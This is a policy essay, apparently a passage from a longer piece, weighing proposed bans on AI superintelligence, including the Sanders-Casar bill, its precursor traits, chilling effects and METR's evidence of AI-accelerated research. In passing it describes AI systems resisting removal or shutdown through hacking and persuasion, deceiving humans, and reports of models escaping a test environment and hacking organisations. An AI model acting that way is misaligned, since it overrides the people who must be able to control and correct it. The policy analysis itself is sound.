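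People who have left the industry are hardly more cautious about dates. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He no longer has a DeepMind product to promote, but he may have left partly because he already expected superintelligence soon. His forecast and Wang's don't show that superintelligence is about to arrive, but they make it unsafe for legislators to assume they have decades.

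### Would it be as powerful as people fear?

Ball's main objection applies even if Turner is right. In his 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year in which he formed his views, Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. More intelligence makes it possible to find patterns faster and better, but it doesn't provide knowledge. He imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle, and doubts that it would grow up to invent all of modern science, because most of what scientists know came from experiments that nobody had done in Aristotle's time.

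Ball also argues that some processes have no shortcut. If rain were about to start on a dry planet, he thinks, no intelligence could work out exactly where every river would run in 50 years any faster than the water would get there. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball sees it in cells, ecosystems and economies. Other knowledge is hard to reach because people hide it or because no one person holds it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC keeps some of its methods secret by law, and others exist only in how its employees work together. An AI system trying to take over the world would need capital, secrets and luck with many unpredictable systems, all while people were watching. Ball therefore thinks AI is highly unlikely to cause human extinction, and that the risk does not justify a ban. He says he would support one if he believed AI could go overnight from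 today's knowledge to fully working molecular machines.

*What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that AI needn't be all-powerful to destroy humanity, because being better than people is enough. This seems right, though incomplete. A general can win a campaign without predicting every storm, by planning better than an opponent who faces the same weather. Ball also wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would loosen one of the limits he relies on. His other limits look much like Wang's list of gaps, but Wang treats them as the last obstacles to superhuman performance in every field, while Ball expects them to remain for a long time.

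Ball's argument works best against a sudden takeover. If a dangerous system needed years to gather money, knowledge and allies, governments would have more time to notice and react, and an early ban would matter less. But the argument doesn't rule out a slow loss of control in which companies hand the system knowledge and authority because doing so is profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on bottlenecks, but theirs are institutional. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everybody can see the problems this causes. Since Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, they would regulate its use and worry less about how fast developers improve it. But a company using AI to build better AI has already deployed it internally, where slow hospitals and cautious regulators can't hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor admit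 in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

### Is the fear a distraction?

Some critics object to how much people talk about superintelligence. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable, attract huge investments and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He notes that since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify spending now but distant enough to put off accountability.

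His evidence that lawmakers have followed the companies' lead is mixed. He points out that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its toughest duties on large future models, but Donald Trump had revoked the order nearly a year before the essay appeared. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks raised people's concern about them without reducing concern about present harms. Their experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Legislators have limited time, so a ban could still crowd out other bills, but Bernie Sanders pairs his ban with attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" and a demand to halt new data centres.

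O'Sullivan's suspicion of the companies doesn't naturally lead to opposing a ban. He complains that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and proposing a ban raises that question. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, also distrusts the companies. He noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down, and concluded that governments should stop the training of new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China.

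Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* (2026) criticizes both camps in Washington's AI debate. It argues that the debate has narrowed to whether "machine gods" will be good or evil, which hides most of what matters about a technology that even its makers don't understand well. It still calls for a serious conversation about regulation, and describes those who would slow AI down as more persuasive than those who would speed it up.

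### What would a ban stop today?

Krishnan's "Stop AI" complaint is hard to reconcile with his doubt that superintelligence is near. A ban on superintelligence alone would stop present work only if some of that work had a real chance of producing it, in which case superintelligence would not be far off. thezvi added that anyone who rejects the ban should say whether companies ought to build superintelligence as soon as they can.

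Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for a ban treaty, has the same problem. It says that the fear rests on fatally flawed assumptions, then warns that restricting AI could deprive humanity of a universal vaccine. If present methods can produce the vaccine without superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't prevent it.

The sceptics' best answer, which Krishnan could give, is that no government would pass a ban on superintelligence alone. Officials can't tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so they would have to inspect or license ordinary AI work too. Ball expects them to allow one new model and forbid the next because it seems too frightening. He also expects industries threatened by AI to lobby the licensing agency, which might then refuse a harmless system because it would put people out of work. The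 ban would therefore do some harm from the first day, even if superintelligence never came. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

This answer is strong against the Sanders bill, whose pause would begin immediately, however distant superintelligence might be. It is weaker against the 2025 statement, which asks for no such pause, and against any law with a trigger well above today's systems. The main cost of such a law would be monitoring for violations.

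A sceptic may still ask why anyone should accept even that for a remote danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments shouldn't prepare for risks until they are immediate. Tegmark's reply is more useful because it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. He told Ball that he would worry about superintelligence whether it took three years or ten, because researchers are closer to knowing how to build it than how to control it. Someone who expects it in 2050 can therefore still support a ban, unless they expect the control problem to be solved first.

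### Acting before interests harden

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and jobs depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

By this reasoning, a sceptic who thinks superintelligence is decades away should see now as an easy time to ban it, because nobody yet earns a living from it. But companies have already raised money on the promise of building it. O'Sullivan noted in 2025 that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which some estimates valued at $500 billion. He also thinks governments delay regulation because they fear handicapping their national champions. The easiest time to ban superintelligence has probably passed, but waiting would make a ban harder still.

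Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it came into general use. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States had been developing its own. The protocol left range-finders and other military lasers legal.

The precedent shows that states can forbid a weapon early, but it offers less support for banning something hypothetical. The negotiators could examine prototypes and knew what a laser does to an eye. Armies also gave up little, because they had other ways to disable an enemy. AI companies would be giving up what they expect to be the most valuable product ever made.

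The protocol also bans only the use and transfer of blinding weapons, so a state can comply without letting inspectors into its laboratories. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover work inside laboratories, since building the system may be the dangerous step. A company could also create superintelligence by accident while trying only to improve its next model, whereas engineers don't build blinding weapons unintentionally.

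## Would a vaguely worded ban stop useful AI work?

A company could create superintelligence by accident, so a law against it would have to cover people who aren't trying to build it. The wider and vaguer the law's wording, the more often ordinary research would come close to what it bans. This would probably have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work for fear that the law covers it. The objection doesn't apply to the 2025 statement, since no one can be prosecuted under it, but it does apply to a treaty, because each state that joined would need a national law to carry it out.

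The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the Sanders bill on the day its sponsors announced it, three weeks before they introduced it. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. But the bill doesn't ban every advance in AI. How much useful work it would stop depends on its wording and on how people behave when they can't tell what it prohibits.

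### How far people stay from an uncertain line

Suppose a law bans AI systems above a capability threshold but leaves the courts to decide what the threshold is. Lawyers' best guess is 100, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A laboratory is considering projects with different capability scores, each of which would earn $10 million if it is lawful and lose $90 million if a court finds it illegal.

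If q is the chance that a court finds a project illegal, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 10(1 − q) − 90q, or 10 − 100q. The project is worthwhile only if q is below 10%, which on these assumptions means a score below 93.6. The laboratory therefore won't build projects that score between 93.6 and 100, even though they are probably lawful.

The margin is the typical error times a multiplier that depends on the penalty. The multiplier is 1.28 in this example. If the possible loss rises to $990 million, the laboratory needs q to be below 1%, and the multiplier rises to 2.33. The table gives the highest score the laboratory would attempt.

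| Loss if illegal | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| $990 million | 88.4 | 76.7 |

Insurers and funders may be more cautious than the laboratory. An insurer that charges $1 million to cover the $90 million loss makes money only if q is below about 1.1%, so it would turn down many projects that the laboratory would accept. If investors insist on insurance, the laboratory can pursue only the projects an insurer will cover, and no insurance can protect a researcher from prison.

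A vague law can also be too weak. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in a 1986 paper on uncertain legal standards that people may comply too much or too little, depending on the penalty and the degree of uncertainty. If the company in the example stood to gain $900 million and lose only $100 million, it would build up to a score of 106.4, or 112.8 if the uncertainty doubled. A vague ban with modest fines could therefore scare universities away from lawful work while rich companies violated it.

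Some supporters of a ban share this worry. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* predicts that such a law would rely on civil fines after the fact, and argues that companies could exploit vague definitions. Severe penalties would deter those companies, but they would also make cautious laboratories stay further away from anything the ban might cover.

### What the Act's words cover

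In September 2026 the Act's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

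The earlier wording is much broader. A system can match people at a broad range of tasks, such as translation, programming, exams and legal drafting, and still be worse than them at most things. The words about easy modification could also cover a model that falls short today but would qualify with better software around it.

Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. The first gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example. The second dropped "undermining", which a prosecutor might have stretched to cover a system that is good at propaganda.

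The Associated Press, which received the bill before its introduction, said it targets a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. By that account, published in the Los Angeles Times, the bill is closer to the second version. None of these descriptions specifies which humans the AI is compared with. Today's leading models may already beat the average adult at most written tasks, but probably not the best specialist in each field. The 2025 statement avoids this problem by covering only AI that outperforms "all humans".

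The Act's wider reach comes from its ban on precursors, which its sponsors included so that the law would apply before superintelligence exists. Del Schlangen, a critic writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill then lists six:

- The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, which comes first on the list.
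- The ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.
- The capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
- The capacity to deceive humans, also in Roll Call's account.
- The capacity to modify its own functions, from the same account.
- Probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* includes among the capabilities that the legislation would prohibit.

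According to Schlangen, the ban would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside a company. A foundation that funds a project would be as liable as the scientist who runs it, and someone who has only downloaded a model might be liable too.

Some of the traits are common if a court reads them literally. Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019, bluffed, so it could deceive humans. A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages modifies its own functions in a sense. A judge would probably look for a way to exclude both, but a developer who could go to prison would want more certainty.

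The phrase "could lead to" is also open-ended, because it sets no minimum probability or time limit. If the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that better memory or longer planning could lead to superintelligence too. The phrase matters much less if the six traits are the complete list.

A court could also strike down a ban worded this loosely. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges could not tell how much risk was enough. The phrase "could lead to" similarly leaves unclear how likely the outcome must be.

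Schlangen's second complaint is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, someone is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A researcher could therefore be convicted without intending to build a banned system, if she knew that her system might well have a banned trait and carried on without a good reason. She would not be reckless if she was unaware of the risk.

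This standard could discourage testing. Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, and a worrying result is good evidence that they knew of the risk, so a small laboratory might prefer not to test. Courts can weaken the incentive to avoid testing by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the Act's new department would monitor the largest systems anyway.

The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk reports that the "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company, revoke its charter and permanently end its business. Penalties this severe are easier to defend when people can tell in advance whether they are breaking the law. Unlike a physicist, who can measure whether she has enriched uranium, an AI developer can't be sure before training a model whether it will be able to deceive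 people.

### Would the Act outlaw systems already in use?

Schlangen argues that, by its sponsors' own description, the Act would outlaw what leading laboratories are developing today. The sponsors say in their September release that AI models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of banned traits.

Schlangen expects a dispute over the word "greatly". METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling is "great", but points out that the bill also covers systems that simply "automate" research.

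A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, particularly a press release written to make the danger sound urgent. "Automate" is also less clear than Schlangen suggests, because it might mean taking over the whole process. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that AI already helps developers write code, run experiments and analyse results, but that no AI has developed its own successor without human help.

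Schlangen has a better case with the ban on hacking. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and one of Meta's models hacked another company. These developers could hardly deny that the models involved were able to hack. Schlangen is therefore probably right about the most advanced systems, even without the press release.

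Neither sponsor appears to have answered him directly, but Casar had already spoken about the bill's scope. According to Roll Call, he told reporters in September that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. In the press release, he said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. He also named recursive self-improvement as a target in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

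Casar therefore intends the Act to stop some existing systems, so Schlangen's finding that it would do so isn't evidence of a drafting mistake. Schlangen also objects that the Act restricts systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but the law restricts nerve gas on the same basis. His criticism is stronger for systems that Casar shows no sign of wanting to ban.

The bill also seems inconsistent. Its pause stops companies from releasing new advanced models but lets those already on the market stay there, while its precursor ban makes it illegal to possess any model with a listed trait. Judges try not to read one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless, so a company could argue that the precursor ban must be narrower than it looks. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the company's existence would be at stake.

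Casar may prefer a shorter bill. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Schlangen notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the shorter bill borrowed only the first trait, it would not cover poker programs, but it would keep the wording most likely to cover academic research on machine learning.

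### Coding, proteins and a university laboratory

The table applies the bill, as the sponsors and reporters describe it, to three kinds of work.

| Work | Superintelligence ban | Precursor ban | Pause on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current frontier model used for coding | Unclear | Caught, if the model can hack or automate AI research | New training caught; models already released can stay in use |
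| A protein-design model | Not caught | Unclear | Not caught below the computing threshold |
| A university project that automates machine-learning experiments | Not caught, if it uses its own small program | Unclear for a small program; caught if it runs on a frontier model with a listed trait | Not caught, unless it modifies an advanced model |

The precursor ban depends on what a system can do, so a frontier model's developer would be breaking the law by possessing it even if a programmer used it only to write accounting software. The programmer's position is less clear. If she sends requests to a model on the developer's computers, she probably doesn't possess it, though her employer might still be deploying it. If her employer runs a downloaded model with the same abilities on its own machines, it possesses and deploys the model.

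Protein-design models are the kind of scientific tool that most supporters of a ban say they want to keep. They are good at one thing, so they aren't superintelligent, and they are relatively small. The developers of ESM3, one of the largest, reported using about 10²⁴ operations to train it, a tenth of the House bill's threshold for the pause.

The weapons trait is harder to rule out. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that protein-design tools could rewrite the genetic sequences of dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and then helped improve the software, but a prosecutor could still call the tools' ability "uplift". Persuasion points out that the same AI might help design both a deadly virus and a vaccine against it, so developers can't always remove the dangerous ability and keep the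 useful one.

The best defence for a protein model is that designing proteins doesn't lead to superintelligence. This would work if the ban covers a system with a listed trait only when it also meets the "could lead to" test. If having a listed trait is enough, a biology laboratory could break a law against superintelligence without bringing superintelligence any closer.

Suppose the university project is a small program that tries thousands of settings for a neural network, a common type of AI model, and keeps the best. Researchers have used such programs for years. The bill's wording could cover any program that automates a step of AI research, as this one does, or only programs that automate the whole process. If the precursor ban has no minimum size, as Schlangen's account suggests, the program's modest computing needs would not exempt it.

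A more ambitious version would ask a frontier model to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Casar would probably see this as a small example of what he wants to stop. The ban covers the project if the underlying model has a listed trait, whether or not the project itself is dangerous.

The university may expect one published paper from the project, while its researchers risk prison and its funders risk prosecution. By the arithmetic above, it should abandon the project at a much lower chance of breaking the law than a company that expects to earn billions would.

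### Research under earlier restrictions

American limits on stem cell research give a rough idea of how much a broad rule can hold back useful research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money to study new ones.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They tracked how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited the field's founding papers before and after the announcement. For comparison, they used RNA interference, another young field of biology, which the policy did not restrict. American output fell 35–40% below what they would have expected without the policy.

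Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners then led a recovery. This suggests that scientists with money and connections can work around a restriction, while others drop out.

The study doesn't separate work that the policy refused to fund from work that researchers could have done but avoided, so not all of the 35–40% is a chilling effect. The policy was milder than the Sanders bill, because it threatened nobody with prison and scientists could find out which cell lines qualified. On the other hand, frontier AI depends much less on federal grants. The closest parallel is with universities, where a loss of funding can end a project.

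Rules on dangerous germs resemble the Act more closely. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not "reasonably justified" by research or another peaceful purpose. A 2002 law added registration and security checks for laboratories that handle listed agents.

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues studied the results by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the listed group. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, and more scientists entered the field. But scientists also left it at a higher rate, which did not happen with the comparison bacterium, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding.

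The growth is evidence against the claim that criminal penalties and a vague exemption inevitably destroy a field. But the government greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters of 2001, which probably hid some of the damage. The funding may also explain part of the higher cost per paper, because new laboratories take time to publish. The Sanders bill would allow longer sentences, and its sponsors have not announced comparable funding for the AI research that would remain legal.

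### Can a ban come before its definitions?

Max Tegmark's comparison with child labour, which people condemned before they had defined it, is fair, because reform often happens that way. After debating the problem for decades, Britain's Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1833, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children.

Dean Ball is also right to reply that child labour is much easier to regulate. England did not register births nationally until 1837, so in the early years of regulation surgeons often judged a child's age by strength and appearance. But even when nobody could prove a child's age, everyone agreed on what turning nine meant, whereas there is no equivalent measure of intelligence.

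Tegmark's comparison therefore defends the 2025 statement much better than it defends the Sanders bill, because the statement only calls for a ban. The bill includes prison terms, so it has to define exactly what it bans, just as Parliament had to choose an age.

The licensing that Tegmark described to Ball is better suited to that stage, because safety standards can target harms instead of intelligence. A regulator could ask a developer to show that a system wouldn't help terrorists make a weapon, without judging how intelligent the system was. Licensing could also reduce the chilling effect. In the earlier example, a laboratory with a binding approval could build a system with a score of 99, because the chance of punishment would be close to zero.

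Licensing has drawbacks too, including delay, paperwork and the whims of regulators that Ball fears. Targeting harms doesn't remove the vagueness either. The Act's wording on weapons already describes a harm, and the protein model shows how unclear that wording is. A regulator would still have to say how much help is too much and what to compare it with.

The Act includes some licensing. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Casar defends compulsory rules by saying that companies in other industries don't set limits based on their own tolerance for risk. But approval would help a university only if it also protected people from prosecution under the precursor ban.

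The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, has withheld its endorsement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

A numerical threshold would give developers more certainty. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Congress would have to approve any alternative definition from the energy secretary. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it would need to leave only a small margin below the threshold.

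The Sanders bill already uses a number for its pause, and it could limit the precursor ban in the same way. It could also state that the list of six traits is complete, exempt specialised scientific tools, and provide for binding advance rulings. These changes would protect the protein laboratory and the small university project without permitting the hacking systems that Casar wants to stop.

A precise rule is easier to evade, however. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 relied partly on lists of features, such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers removed those features to sell very similar rifles legally. An AI company could likewise stay just below a computing threshold. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous system with much less computing, the threshold that exempted the protein model would also exempt that system.

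## Would a ban that starts at superintelligence come too late?

Some of the people who fear superintelligence most are alarmed by narrowing a ban to spare ordinary research, because they think a ban that begins only at superintelligence would begin too late. By the time a system meets the definition, a company may have been using it internally for months. The system is a set of files, so employees or thieves may have copied it. It would also be better than people at hacking and persuasion, and might use both to stop anyone from removing it. The Sanders bill would have a new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the department might be unable to do so.

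In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He has applied the same reasoning to the scope of a ban as well as its timing. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote in 2024, would prohibit both superintelligence and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would restrict some kinds of AI research and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that many existing models exceed.

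*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, written by a lawyer, argues that if a law bans any AI that could cause human extinction, courts can't apply it until the damage is done, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". This is less of a problem for the 2025 statement, which defines superintelligence by what it can do, so a court could, at least in principle, act before any harm occurs.

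The objection therefore applies most strongly to a law or treaty that uses the statement's definition without adding an earlier trigger. The Sanders bill largely avoids it by banning precursors and pausing advanced AI. The statement has no trigger, so whoever drafts the law must solve this problem.

### From automated research to a court order

The fear that a ban would come too late rests on a sequence of events that begins when AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes this shift at one company. From 2023 to 2025, employees copied short pieces of code from chatbots. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, then began to edit whole files, and they can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic does not date, models would build and train their own successors.

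Progress then speeds up, because a better model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build another.

Companies also use new models internally before they release them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, so the public could not see what they could do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, but the unreleased models undermine that argument.

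Even people with inside access can be slow to recognise that AI has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached it. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed in part, finding it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

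Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the company took almost four months to say so.

At that point a regulator would still have to obtain the findings, decide that they met the legal definition, issue an order and probably defend it in court. Anthropic had invited METR in, but a company facing dissolution would have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence.

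### How far AI could move in six months

Suppose a regulator needs six months to establish that a system has crossed the ban's threshold and to enforce an order. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during the delay. In general, the growth factor is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time.

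The result depends heavily on both numbers. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the more recent pace at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The table shows how much task length grows during delays of one, six and twelve months.

| Doubling time | One month | Six months | Twelve months |
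|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

These figures assume that the trend continues and that the company keeps developing AI while the regulator works. A court could prevent much of the growth by suspending the work at the start of the case. The six months are also an assumption, since no government has enforced such a law. An AI system that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. METR's measure also rests on well-specified tasks and a 50% success rate.

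A slower regulator has to set a lower trigger for a ban. Suppose lawmakers want to stop AI before it can do a task that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months and the government takes six months to act, they would have to set the trigger at about 57 hours. Systems whose limit is between 57 and 160 hours would then be illegal, though they could have been allowed if the government acted immediately.

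### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys.

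They estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. One of their main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but was very uncertain. If that guess is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

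Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the staff also described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

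METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR also relies on the companies it studies for access and computing credits, although it takes no payment from them.

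The more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he said full disclosure could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. He has a point, but any regulator that relied on public evidence would find the work just as hard to check.

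The report still deserves weight because it surprised people who had no incentive to exaggerate. thezvi noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's estimates have risen as it has included newer models. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Estimates would rise in this way if progress were accelerating and measurements lagged behind it, but three overlapping estimates are too few to establish a trend.

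Anthropic has not claimed that any released model has caused a sustained doubling. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Its filing to investors came the next day. As Zinner points out, the two are consistent because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

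A separate Anthropic index tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that the share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the figure. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, but six months of self-graded data can't support much confidence in that projection.

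OpenAI claimed in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, people also had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick on "early signs of recursive self-improvement". None of these claims has had an outside check comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

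### Does faster research feed itself?

A one-off doubling of pace would be much less alarming than one that led to further doublings. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

As a simple model, suppose that each time AI's task length doubles, AI can do 1.5 times as much useful research in a given time. But the easy discoveries run out, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes 1.35/1.5, or 0.9, times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6.

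Over six months this makes little difference, since task length grows by a factor of 2.9 instead of 2.8. Over two years it grows by a factor of more than 400, compared with 64 at a steady pace. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes longer than the last, and task length grows by a factor of only about 29 in two years. A slow regulator has a problem in all three cases, but a legislature that spent two years debating the law would fall furthest behind if the feedback were self-sustaining.

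METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, and saw a significant risk of faster acceleration. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

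### Where an earlier trigger could go

Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a compute limit applies regardless of what a model is for. The limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is roughly the amount used to train the protein-design model ESM3, so drafters would have to exempt such models or risk banning them.

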